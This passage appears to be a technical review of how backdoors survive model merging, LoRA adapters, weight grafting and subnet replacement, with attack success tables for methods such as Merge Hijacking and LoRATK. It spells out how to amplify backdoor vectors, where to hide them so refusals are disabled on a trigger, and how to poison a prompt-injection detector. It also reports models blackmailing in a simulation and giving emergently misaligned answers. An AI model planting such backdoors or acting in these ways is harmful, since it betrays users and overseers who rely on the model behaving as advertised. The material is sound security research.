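backdoor vector = backdoored weights − clean fine-tuned weights

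The donor's update is the clean update plus the backdoor vector, and merging multiplies both by the same coefficient. When researchers added increasing multiples of a backdoor vector to a clean model, the attack success rate rose steeply while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. A later section discusses subtracting such a vector as a defence.

The separation is imperfect. Two training runs with different random seeds end at different weights even when neither contains a backdoor, so part of any backdoor vector is noise from training.

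Pawlak and colleagues also distinguish injected triggers from inherent ones. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, that has no special effect on the base model until the model is trained on tampered examples. An inherent trigger is a pattern that fools the model by exploiting a weakness the base model already has. The attacker needs the base model's weights to search for such a pattern, but every contributor to a merge has them. BadNets uses an injected trigger, and BadMerging uses an inherent one.

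In merges made entirely from clean donors, the injected triggers had no effect, but the inherent ones often still worked.

### One bad donor among ten

The hardest test for a backdoor is a merge in which all the donors have learned the same task. Developers make such merges because averaging several versions of a model can give better accuracy than the best single version. Pawlak and colleagues merged one bad donor with nine clean ones, each with a coefficient of 0.1, and in another experiment with five clean ones at 0.2. They used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the results over five target classes. The attack success rates were:

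| Trigger and attack | CIFAR-100, 5 clean | CIFAR-100, 9 clean | ImageNet-100, 5 clean | ImageNet-100, 9 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected, BadNets | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Injected, sparse vector | 100% | 12.2% | 100% | 29.5% |
| Inherent, BadMerging | 34.9% | 27.3% | 97.0% | 84.0% |
| Inherent, sparse vector | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers designed the sparse vectors as their own attack. They compare one backdoored model with several clean ones to get several backdoor vectors, then combine only the entries that have the same sign in all of them. On CIFAR-100 with nine clean donors, averaging the vectors without selecting entries left the inherent trigger at 27.6%, and keeping a random selection raised it only to 35.9%. The choice of entries evidently matters, probably because those that change sign between comparisons are mostly training noise.

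So inherent triggers survive dilution better, but other triggers can survive it too. With a sparse vector, even a plain fixed patch worked every time at a coefficient of 0.2. At 0.1, with nine clean donors, its success rate fell to 12–30%. This sudden drop fits the threshold account in the worked example.

BadMerging averaged only 27.3% on CIFAR-100, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported that it stayed above 90% in merges of models for the same task. The choice of target class or the randomness of training may explain the gap, because the 27.3% average has a standard deviation of 12 points. The results also depend heavily on the data, as the attack reached 84% on ImageNet-100.

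Clean donors for the same task hinder a backdoor more than clean donors for other tasks do. When Pawlak and colleagues replaced the five clean CIFAR-100 donors with donors for cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets, BadMerging's success rate rose from 34.9% to 99.9% at the same coefficient. Zhang and colleagues explain that the updates of donors for different tasks are almost orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04, so they hardly interfere with one another. Between CIFAR-100 donors, Pawlak and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.56. The CIFAR-100 donors all strengthen the right answer on the attacked images, whereas a donor for satellite images leaves those scores nearly unchanged.

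The attack's success also depends on the merging method and the encoder. With nine clean donors, TIES raised BadMerging's success rate on CIFAR-100 to 58.2% but lowered it on ImageNet-100 to 67.4%. With task arithmetic and a larger image encoder, ViT-L/14, the rates were only 0.1% and 0.3%. The researchers suspect that this encoder is harder to attack because it processes pictures in smaller squares. With another type of encoder, ConvNeXt, the rates were 11.0% and 4.0%. Zhang and colleagues had also tested ViT-L/14, in merges of donors for different tasks, and the success rate fell by only about 8–10 points. A large encoder therefore offers limited protection by itself, but it stopped BadMerging when combined with many clean donors for the same task. The sparse version of the attack still reached 32.2% and 94.1% in that setting.

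All these experiments assume a single malicious donor. Backdoors from two donors might reinforce each other, since Pawlak and colleagues found that adding a second backdoor vector could strengthen the first. The effect was strong when the patches differed only in their random starting point or their position in the picture, and weaker when the attacks had different target classes or tasks. The backdoor vectors of inherent triggers are also more alike than those of BadNets, with an average cosine similarity on CIFAR-100 of 0.60 compared with 0.39. Attackers working independently may therefore exploit much the same weakness in a popular base model.

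### Whether the donor carries an inherent trigger

If an inherent trigger works on the base model, it is not obvious that a bad donor transfers anything. The four measurements from the first section help test this, and Zhang and colleagues report them for BadMerging under task arithmetic. The version of the attack with the special patch but no backdoor training serves as the clean control, because its donor is effectively untampered.

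| Model tested with the inherent trigger | On-task | Off-task |
|---|---|---|
| Bad donor alone | 100% | – |
| Merge of the five other donors | 96.4% | 61.1% |
| Merge with the bad donor | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Merge with a clean donor instead (clean control) | 18.2% | 48.4% |

In the on-task column, adding the bad donor to the other five raises the success rate by less than 2 points, which suggests that it contributed almost nothing. But replacing it with a clean donor lowers the rate by 80 points, which suggests that it was responsible for nearly all of the success.

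Tested alone, the clean CIFAR-100 donor gave the attacker's class on only 0.45% of triggered pictures, so ordinary training for a task removes most of the base model's weakness on that task. In a merge, a clean donor passes on part of this resistance. The bad donor learned the same task, but its training preserved and strengthened the response to the patch. It therefore carries a backdoor in the sense that its weights make the merged model far more vulnerable than a clean donor's would, although the weakness was already in the base model.

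The donor's contribution is clearer in the off-task attack. The five other donors, including the one trained on cars, partly resist the patch on their own. The bad donor raises their rate by 35 points and the clean control's by 48 points.

Discarding a suspect donor may therefore not make the merge safe. In the on-task case, the same patch still worked on 96.4% of pictures when the donor was left out of the merge. Replacing it with a clean donor helped, but how much depended on the merging method. The patch still worked on 52.3% of pictures under TIES and 42.2% under RegMean, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to those methods leaving the merged model closer to the base. In Pawlak and colleagues' all-clean merges, inherent triggers weakened as the number of donors for the same task grew, but adding donors for different tasks did not help.

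An investigator can find out where the weakness comes from by testing the trigger on the base model. If the trigger works there, other models built on that base may share the weakness, whether or not they are merged, although fine-tuning for the task under attack can remove most of it.

### Why features change almost linearly

The worked example assumed that scores change in proportion to the coefficient. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so this needs some justification. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that models fine-tuned from the same base come surprisingly close to it. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two such models, α a number between 0 and 1, and f(θ) the features that a given layer computes from an input. Cross-task linearity is the approximate equality

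f(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf(θ₁) + (1 − α)f(θ₂)

Averaging two models' weights gives nearly the same features as running both models and averaging their features. If this holds for a picture with the trigger, merging moves the picture's features from those a clean model produces towards those the backdoored donor produces, and the merging coefficient determines how far.

Zhou and colleagues checked the equality in small image networks, in larger vision models and in T5, a family of text models. The features on the two sides usually matched closely in both direction and length. The shared base makes this possible. In image networks, the match improved with longer pre-training and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

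The researchers also derived a limit on the error, and Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, apply a version of it to backdoored merges. For a single feature,

error ≤ ½ × α(1 − α) × H × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. H is the largest curvature along the straight line between them, where curvature is how quickly the feature's sensitivity to the weights changes. Zhou and colleagues include an additional term for higher-order effects, which Zhu and colleagues avoid by assuming that the curvature stays below H along the entire line.

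The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 for an equal average, 0.21 at 0.3 and 0.09 at 0.1, so the guarantee is tightest when one model dominates. The distance between the models matters more, because doubling it quadruples the limit on the error. Linearity may therefore fail when fine-tuning has moved the models far apart or when the network curves sharply between them. There is no reason to expect it to hold between models that do not share a base. Amplifying a donor's update also raises the limit, and tripling the update makes the limit between the base model and the donor nine times as high. The actual error can be much smaller than this limit.

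Even task arithmetic does not fit the guarantee exactly. With six donors at a coefficient of 0.3 each, the coefficients sum to 1.8. The merged model therefore equals an average of six models whose updates are each scaled to 1.8 times normal strength, rather than an average of the donors themselves, and the approximation has to hold at those greater distances from the base model. Zhou and colleagues found a close match when they merged two updates at a coefficient of 0.4 each, which corresponds to a strength of 0.8.

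The approximation broke down for some pictures in the BadMerging experiments. Zhang and colleagues found triggered pictures that the model assigned to the attacker's class at coefficients of 0 and 1 but not at 0.3. They attribute this to a curved boundary around the class. A bend in the path of the features is a more likely cause, because a CLIP classifier's scores are linear in the features. If the features had moved in a straight line, any picture misclassified at both ends would have been misclassified everywhere in between. Training the donor on blended features leaves a safety margin against such bends. On the large ViT-L/14 encoder, this training raised the attack's success rate from a poor level to about 90%.

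### Language models and low-rank donors

Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work, so evidence that backdoors survive merging in these models has to come from testing them directly. Most donors for language models are adapters, which can make an attack harder. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoBAM*, found that attacks on merging became much less effective when the attacker trained the malicious donor with LoRA instead of changing all its weights. In their method, the attacker compensates by training one malicious and one benign adapter, then combining their weights to amplify the components that serve the backdoor.

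In the worked example, with the patch that has no effect on the base, enlarging the update k times gives the wrong class a lead of −4 + 10kλ. For the backdoor to work, k must exceed 1.33 when the coefficient λ is 0.3, and 4 when it is 0.1. Enlarging the update may stop the donor from working properly even before anyone merges it.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared LoBAM with their own attack, Merge Hijacking, on three language models, training every donor with LoRA. Like LoBAM, Merge Hijacking amplifies a backdoor vector, but it first removes many of the vector's smaller entries and afterwards trains the donor to do its advertised task well. Each merged model combined three donors, one trained to recognise paraphrases, one to match questions to answers and one to detect hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, and the attack succeeded if the model answered with one fixed, irrelevant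 word.

A plain backdoor worked on every triggered input in the donor but on none after merging. This was true for all three language models and all four merging methods. The table gives the success rates of the stronger attacks on the bad donor's own task. The LoBAM results use the milder of two amplification strengths. Model Breadcrumbs discards both the largest and the smallest entries of each update, and DELLA is a form of DARE that is more likely to drop small entries.

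| Language model | Attack | Task arithmetic | Model Breadcrumbs | DARE | DELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LoBAM | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Merge Hijacking | 100% | 92.6% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-7B | LoBAM | 75.6% | 72.4% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-7B | Merge Hijacking | 100% | 90.2% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B | LoBAM | 87.6% | 80.2% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Merge Hijacking | 100% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

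With stronger amplification, LoBAM also reached 100% in every merge, but its donors then failed at their advertised task, recognising paraphrases. Their accuracy was 0% on Llama and Mistral and 18% on Qwen, compared with more than 80% for clean donors. Even at the milder strength, the LoBAM donor on Llama scored 6%, while the Merge Hijacking donor scored about 81%, the same as a clean one. A developer who tried a LoBAM donor like these before merging it would reject it. LoBAM was originally an attack on image models, where Yin and colleagues report that it is hard to detect, so the damage may come partly from adapting it to language models.

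These backdoors come from the donor. A model would not ordinarily answer a question about paraphrases with the attacker's word, and the plain backdoor, which used the same trigger and target word, had a 0% success rate after merging, so it serves almost as a clean control. The success rates were also nearly the same on the other two donors' tasks. A language model can give the same fixed reply on any task, whereas an attacker targeting an image classifier has to choose a class that belongs to a particular task.

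When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of models merged by task arithmetic from two to six, the attack still succeeded every time. In three-model merges with coefficients that summed to 1, the attack was weak when the backdoored donor had a very small coefficient but already strong at 0.2, well below an equal share of 0.33. Dilution still limits the attack, but at a lower coefficient than developers would normally choose for a donor they wanted to use.

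The form of the trigger mattered more than the number of models. In the default merge, a rare word triggered the backdoor every time, a whole sentence about 87% of the time, a grammatical pattern 78% and a pair of symbols about 55%. Success also declined when the attacker wanted a longer reply. The high rates in the table therefore apply to an easy case, in which a one-word trigger produces a one-word reply. Backdoors that change a model's behaviour more broadly may not survive as well.

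Merges with other people's published models gave somewhat lower attack success rates. When Yuan and colleagues merged a bad donor with two public mathematics models based on Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded on 81.2% of paraphrase questions and 76.8% of GSM8K problems. When they merged a bad donor trained on GSM8K with a public programming model, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of GSM8K problems and 93.0% of programming problems.

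Some of the paper's numbers look like copying errors. The Merge Hijacking rates under Model Breadcrumbs are identical for Qwen and Mistral on all three tasks, and the success rates for a merge with two bad donors are identical to accuracy figures from a different experiment. The main result does not depend on either set of numbers, but the paper provides no usable evidence about merges with more than one bad donor.

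The comparison by Yuan and colleagues also leaves open whether inherent triggers, which already affect the base model, survive merging in language models. BadMerging scored 0%, but Yuan and colleagues had left out its search for such a trigger. Their version also failed in the donor model alone, so the merge had no working backdoor to dilute.

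## Adapters and weight updates added to another model

Averaging weakens a donor's backdoor because it shrinks the donor's whole update. But a user who adds a single adapter to a model normally applies the full update, so a backdoor in the adapter is as strong as when its maker tested it.

### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced these adapters as a substitute for fine-tuning all of a model's weights that uses fewer computing resources. Training leaves the original matrix W fixed and changes only B and A, the two thin matrices whose product the adapter adds to W. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A.

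A small example shows how such an update can hold a backdoor. Suppose a layer receives two numbers. The first is 1 when the input is a harmful request, and the second is 1 when the input contains the trigger. The layer computes a score for refusing and a score for complying, and the model does whichever scores higher. Let

W = [2 1; 1 0], B = [−1; 2], A = [0 1]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Then

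BA = [0 −1; 0 2] and W + BA = [2 0; 1 2]

| Input | W alone | W + ½BA | W + BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuse 2, comply 1 | Refuse 2, comply 1 | Refuse 2, comply 1 |
| Harmful request with trigger | Refuse 3, comply 1 | Refuse 2.5, comply 2 | Refuse 2, comply 3 |

Because of the zero in A, the request has no effect on the adapter's output, so the scores stay the same when there is no trigger. With the trigger, the adapter lowers the refusal score by 1 and raises the compliance score by 2, which reverses the decision. At half strength, the model still refuses. This adapter has rank 1, so both rows of BA are multiples of A, while an adapter of rank 16 can combine sixteen such patterns.

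Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r. Below, "normal strength" means the user keeps the constant from training, and "triple strength" means the user triples it.

An operator who has added an adapter's update BA to the model's weights W can recover W by subtracting BA, as Hu and colleagues point out. This also removes any backdoor the adapter introduced, provided the operator still has the adapter file and nobody has trained the combined model since.

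Adding two adapters at normal strength gives W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Neither update shrinks, but they can still interfere. In the example, a second adapter would cancel the backdoor if it raised the refusal score on triggered requests by more than 1. If the second adapter changes different matrices, the two updates are not added together and affect each other only through the activations passed between layers.

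### Adapters that change different matrices

Each layer of a language model contains attention matrices, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. An adapter can change either group or both. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted parts of a backdoored mathematics adapter to find where the backdoor was. The complete adapter inserted a company's name into 92.5% of answers on a certain topic. Deleting the feed-forward part reduced this rate to 35% without lowering the adapter's mathematics score. Deleting any one of the four attention parts left the rate between 75% and 95%.

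The follow-up, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), used this to spread one backdoor through many adapters. The attacker trains an adapter that contains only the backdoor, adds it to other people's useful adapters without further training, and publishes the results. This means the attacker performs the merge and chooses its coefficients. Attackers in the previous section couldn't do this, so LoBAM had to amplify its low-rank update for it to survive someone else's averaging.

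Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it insult the user, and the third made it refuse harmless requests. The figures below are averages over the three backdoors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with task adapters for commonsense reasoning.

| Merged adapter | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task adapter alone | – | 87.5% |
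| Backdoor and task adapter change the same matrices | 55.3% | 85.9% |
| Backdoor adapter changes only feed-forward matrices | 95.8% | 84.8% |

The average of 55.3% combines widely different results. When both adapters changed only the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices, the model complied with every harmful request that contained the trigger. But it insulted the user only 11% of the time and refused harmless requests only 14.5% of the time. Compliance may survive more easily because the update only has to suppress a refusal. The model may also have complied partly because it refused less in general, with or without the trigger. An incomplete trigger set off the insults and refusals only about 4% of the time, but the researchers give no such figure for compliance.

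Using separate matrices only partly explains why the backdoor survives. When two adapters both changed all four attention matrices, the backdoor still succeeded 96.5% of the time. When the task adapter also changed the feed-forward matrices, the feed-forward backdoor succeeded 95.0% of the time, although the researchers applied it at more than normal strength in that test. Overlap makes a backdoor more likely to be lost, but feed-forward matrices also seem to be a good place to store one.

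Newer adapters leave less room for this separation. In 2025, Liu and colleagues counted 1,836 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, of which 1,299 changed only the query and value matrices. They also counted 796 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, of which 558 changed both the attention and the feed-forward matrices.

Adapter strength still matters when the matrices are separate. Halving the strength of both adapters reduced the feed-forward backdoor's success rate from 91.4% to 66.6%. An attacker cannot always make up for such losses by increasing the strength, because doubling the backdoor adapter's strength while leaving the task adapter's unchanged also reduced the success rate, to 63.7%, and lowered commonsense accuracy from 84.9% to 64.8%.

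Some merges noticeably reduced performance. Adding the feed-forward backdoor, mostly at normal strength, lowered the Llama programming adapters' score from 43.7% to 34.9%. On Mistral, where the researchers used one and a half to two times normal strength, the score fell from 34.3% to 19.7%. A user who tried such an adapter on programming might well discard it.

Adapters can also carry backdoors into image generators. *When LoRA Betrays* reports a 99.8% success rate for an adapter that makes a text-to-image model produce a chosen picture when the prompt contains the trigger.

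### The re-test on Qwen and Llama

Li and colleagues repeated the feed-forward attack on two smaller models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained a task adapter that changed only attention matrices, added a backdoor adapter that changed only feed-forward matrices, and counted refusals on 99 harmful prompts. The ranges cover two ways of presenting the trigger.

| Model | Refusals before merging | Refusals after merging |
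|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 98–99% | 9–10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0–2% | 4–5% |

After the merge, the Qwen model almost entirely stopped refusing prompts, while its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by only about one percentage point. The Llama model refused almost nothing even before the merge, so it was not a useful test of the attack. Its nominal attack success rate of 95–96% is the share of prompts it did not refuse, which was even higher before the merge.

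The Qwen result shows that the adapter disabled refusals, but not that it carried a backdoor, because the survey does not report how often the merged model refused without the trigger. The model might comply with harmful requests even without it. In another of the survey's experiments, an adapter trained on data with 5% harmful examples and no trigger reduced the same model's refusal rate to 6%. Ordinary adapter training is a less likely cause of the lost refusals, because an adapter trained on 5,000 harmless instructions left the refusal rate at 99%.

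### How much poisoned data an adapter needs

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in an adapter that turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a detector of prompt injections, texts that try to take over an AI system by giving it new instructions. The backdoor makes the classifier label an injection as harmless when the trigger comes before it. Lelle added between 0 and 50 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 clean ones.

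With 10 or fewer poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on at most 1.7% of the 60 injections in the test set, the same as for an adapter trained without any. With 25, it succeeded on all 60. Lelle then trained three adapters with different random seeds for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24.

| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
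| 18 | 46% | 14 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs averaged 95–97% throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed the backdoor. In the middle of the range, whether the attack worked depended largely on the random seed. Lelle attributes this to which examples were poisoned, but the seed also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data, and the experiment does not separate the three.

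The number of poisoned examples needed for a reliable backdoor depends on the model and the adapter. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, five examples gave 58% success, and 15 were enough for a fully reliable backdoor. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples gave a strong backdoor with two seeds and about 30% success with the third. On the small Qwen model, 25 examples gave 100% success with adapters of rank 16 and 32 but only 53% with one of rank 8, although the rank-8 adapter did the classification task just as well. A low rank can therefore weaken a backdoor without reducing performance on the advertised task, at least when poisoned data are scarce.

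A one-word classification is an easy behaviour to plant, but Li and colleagues could not effectively plant a backdoor in a computer-operating agent by training adapters on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They had to train all the weights instead.

### How the trigger spreads

Lelle's adapter also responded to phrases that were not in its training data. The trigger was a citation of one document in a numbered series of internet standards. With 50 poisoned examples, the small Qwen model gave these rates:

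| Text placed before the injection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
| Other documents and sections in the same series | 96% |
| The same series without a section number | 90% |
| Similar citations of other standards | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The adapter had learned to respond to the abbreviation that names the series, not to technical citations in general. Other citations from the series triggered it more often as the number of poisoned examples rose. With 20 poisoned examples, the trained trigger worked 53% of the time and other citations from the series worked 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%.

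When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on the same kind of data, its two strong backdoors instead responded mainly to the ordinary short word that opened the trigger phrase. Phrases beginning with that word in lower case activated the backdoors 89–96% of the time, while other phrases did so 6–10% of the time. A longer word beginning with the same letters also worked. A clean Llama adapter responded to fewer than 1% of either kind of phrase, so the base model did not already have this weakness.

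An investigator who knows the phrase in the poisoned data does not know everything that will set off the backdoor, because that also depends on the model being trained. A trigger as broad as a common word is likely to fire by accident, which makes the attack harder to hide. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff between attack success and false triggering, which the attacker controls by adjusting the weight of an adapter's poisoned part.

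### Behaviours without a trigger

So far the adapters have stayed on the model they were made for. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained weight updates on a base model and added them to its post-trained version, the one that later training had turned into an assistant. They call this grafting. The arithmetic is

grafted = post-trained + update = base + update + (post-trained − base)

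which is a merge of two updates, each with a coefficient of 1.

Their updates mostly came from training on invented documents, such as news articles and company reports, that describe a model with some unusual trait. Four of the traits came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden "quirks" for testing whether auditors can find them. These four were concern for animal welfare, optimism, self-promotion and writing programs that merely satisfy the tests. A user would not know about these quirks from the model's description, but they are not backdoors because no trigger controls them.

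The researchers asked each model 200 questions designed to bring out its quirk, and another language model scored the answers by a fixed set of criteria. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over the four quirks.

| Model | Unmodified | Directly trained | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

Measured against the unmodified models, to account for ordinary answers that already meet the criteria, grafting produced about 80% of the effect of direct training on Qwen but only about a third on Llama. The beliefs in the documents transferred better than the behaviour, especially on Llama. Both grafted models gave the invented companies and products a 98% chance of being real, slightly more than the directly trained models did.

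In AuditBench, a second round of training teaches the model to hide its quirk. Grafted Llama scored 32.1 points below directly trained Llama before this round and 2.1 points below after it. The second round includes some examples of the quirk itself, which may have strengthened a behaviour that the graft had left weak.

Grafting also had fewer side effects. The unmodified Qwen3-14B assigned a 1% probability to Harry Potter being a real person. Direct training on the invented documents raised this to 55%, and grafting raised it to 25%. Odd answers like these might alert a user that someone has tampered with a model, and a grafted model would give fewer of them.

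An adapter can keep much of its effect when added to later versions of the model it was trained on, even after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning have changed the weights. Nutter and colleagues tested this with the animal-welfare quirk on the OLMo-3 family, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. They trained an adapter on a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint from before post-training and added it to later checkpoints on two branches, one for ordinary instructions and one for written reasoning. On the final instruction model, the transplanted adapter scored 42.4, compared with 57.0 for direct training. On the final reasoning model, the scores were 51.0 and 55.1. The gap was 14–22 points across the instruction branch and 4–7 across the reasoning branch.

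### Emergent misalignment at higher strength

The grafts above used normal strength. The results were very different for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on conversations containing bad medical or risky financial advice, some on the Qwen3-14B base model and some directly on the post-trained one. They then asked the post-trained model with each adapter eight harmless questions, collected about 2,400 answers per condition, and counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

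| Training data | Directly trained, normal strength | Grafted, normal strength | Grafted, higher strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 15.0% | 0.13% | 15.8% (triple strength) |
| Risky financial advice | 17.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% (2.5 times) |

At normal strength, the grafted models seemed unaffected. The 0.13% amounts to about three answers. At triple strength, the medical graft matched direct training. Weak training does not explain the difference. The grafted adapters had somewhat larger weights than the directly trained ones, and training them three times as long still produced no misalignment at normal strength.

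Amplification alone can disrupt a model, so the higher misalignment rates should be interpreted with some caution. The grafted models stayed mostly coherent at their peak rates of misalignment, with coherence scores of 92% and 87%, while the directly trained medical model had fallen below 80% at only 1.25 times normal strength. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation for the misalignment. Grafting an adapter trained on good advice at triple strength would test this more directly.

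Nutter and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not depend on post-training, because the base model already has what it needs to learn the behaviour. The experiment supports this for learning the behaviour, but the misaligned answers came from a post-trained model, whose weights may have contributed to them. If the base model gave similar answers with the update at triple strength, that would show the update was enough without post-training.

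### A constitutional update that prevents blackmail

Grafts can also carry wanted behaviour. Nutter and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about a constitution, a statement of the values a model should follow. They compared it with a control version trained only on general text. To make the graft, they calculated the difference between the two versions' weights before post-training and added it to the post-trained control. They then ran a simulation in which the model could blackmail someone, 400 times for each version.

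| Stage | Control | Constitutional documents before post-training | Constitutional graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

At normal strength, the graft nearly eliminated blackmail, while training on the same documents before post-training did much less. Before supervised fine-tuning, the constitutional model blackmailed in 0% of runs and the control in 19%, but post-training undid most of this benefit. The graft avoided this because the researchers added it after post-training. They did not test whether it would survive further training.

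The animal-welfare quirk gave a similar result when the researchers built and post-trained their own versions of Qwen3-14B. The control scored 29, the model that saw the documents before post-training scored 46, and the graft scored 72. So adding an update late can produce a stronger behaviour than ordinary training on the same material, and the same would be true of a harmful update.

### Shared ancestry and strength

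An update changes particular weights, so it has its intended effect only if those weights play much the same role in the target as in the model it came from. A post-trained model starts from its base model's weights and, judging by the OLMo-3 results, keeps enough of their organisation for an old update to work. All the transfers described here stay within a family of models that share a base, so they are not evidence that an update would work on a model trained separately from scratch, even one whose matrices have the same dimensions.

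Even when models share an ancestor, the strength an update needs can depend on its training data. On Qwen3-14B, updates from documents had most of their effect at normal strength, while those from harmful conversations needed two and a half to three times as much. Nutter and colleagues saw this mismatch only with conversational data, plausibly because post-training changes how a model behaves in conversation far more than what it has learned from documents, so a conversational update from the base model has more to counteract. The weak quirks on Llama suggest that post-training can also weaken updates from documents to some extent.

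At normal strength, the medical graft gave misaligned answers 0.13% of the time, so a test of 100 answers would find no misaligned ones almost nine times out of ten. If a user then tripled the adapter's strength because its advertised effect seemed too weak, about one answer in six could be misaligned.

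## Replaced neurons, layers and memory tables

An added update leaves the target's own weights in place. In a replacement, the developer discards some of those weights and puts the donor's in their place. If m is a grid with ones for the weights that the donor supplies and zeros everywhere else, then

new target = m × donor + (1 − m) × old target

This has the same form as the formula for pasting a trigger patch onto a picture. The replaced part uses the donor's weights at full strength, so a backdoor there is not diluted as it would be by averaging. Any piece of the backdoor elsewhere in the donor is not transferred.

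The new part must also be able to use signals from the target's earlier layers and produce signals that the target's later layers can use. Two models can hold the same information in different places. Take the backdoored layer from the previous section, [2 0; 1 2], whose first input is 1 for a harmful request and whose second input is 1 for the trigger. Suppose another donor has the same backdoor, but its earlier layers produce these two inputs in the opposite order. Its backdoored layer has the columns swapped to match, [0 2; 2 1], so this donor behaves exactly like the first. A developer then moves the swapped layer into a target that uses the original order.

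| Input | Swapped layer in the donor | Swapped layer in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuse 2, comply 1 | Refuse 0, comply 2 |
| Harmful request with trigger | Refuse 2, comply 3 | Refuse 2, comply 3 |

Once transplanted, the backdoor makes the target comply with every harmful request, with or without the trigger. This is less likely when the donor and target share a base model, because fine-tuning usually doesn't change the order of the signals.

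### A chain of neurons that works in any classifier

An attacker can avoid the problem by making the part independent of the target's signals. In *Subnet Replacement*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) did this with image classifiers by replacing a chain of neurons, only one or two wide in each layer, that runs from the input image almost to the output. Their attacker knows the model's architecture and can write to its file or memory, but doesn't know its weights.

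The chain takes its input from the picture itself, so it doesn't need the target's features. Zeros on all the connections between the chain and its neighbours keep the rest of the network from disturbing it. At its far end, the chain feeds only the score of the attacker's class. Its output is about 0 for ordinary pictures and a large number for pictures with the trigger. If r is the score that the rest of the network gives the attacker's class and s is the chain's output, then

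score of the attacker's class = r + s

If the rest of the network scores the right class 12 points above the attacker's class, and the chain adds s = 20 points to the attacker's class, the attacker's class wins by 8. The network's other weights affect the result only through the size of the right class's lead, and an attacker can choose an s larger than any lead such networks normally produce.

Qi, Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on ten VGG-16 classifiers, which they had trained from different random starting points. On average, the trigger worked on 0.77% of pictures before the replacement and 96.01% after it, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.31 percentage points. The chain took up less than 0.05% of the network.

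Qi, Xie and colleagues tested other classifiers in a fuller paper, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021). The table gives medians over ten replacements, with accuracy losses in percentage points. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Classifier | Data | Attack success | Accuracy loss |
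|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 13.56 |

The attack worked equally well in every case, but it reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. The loss presumably comes from the neurons that the chain replaces, and each neuron contributes more to the output in a narrow network such as MobileNet-V2. An owner who measured accuracy would probably notice a loss of 9 to 14 points but overlook one of 0.24 points.

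This kind of isolation is harder in language models. All their layers read from and write to one shared stream of numbers, and normalisation steps rescale each number by the size of all the others. A chain that works in any VGG-16 may therefore have no equivalent in a transformer, the architecture of most language models.

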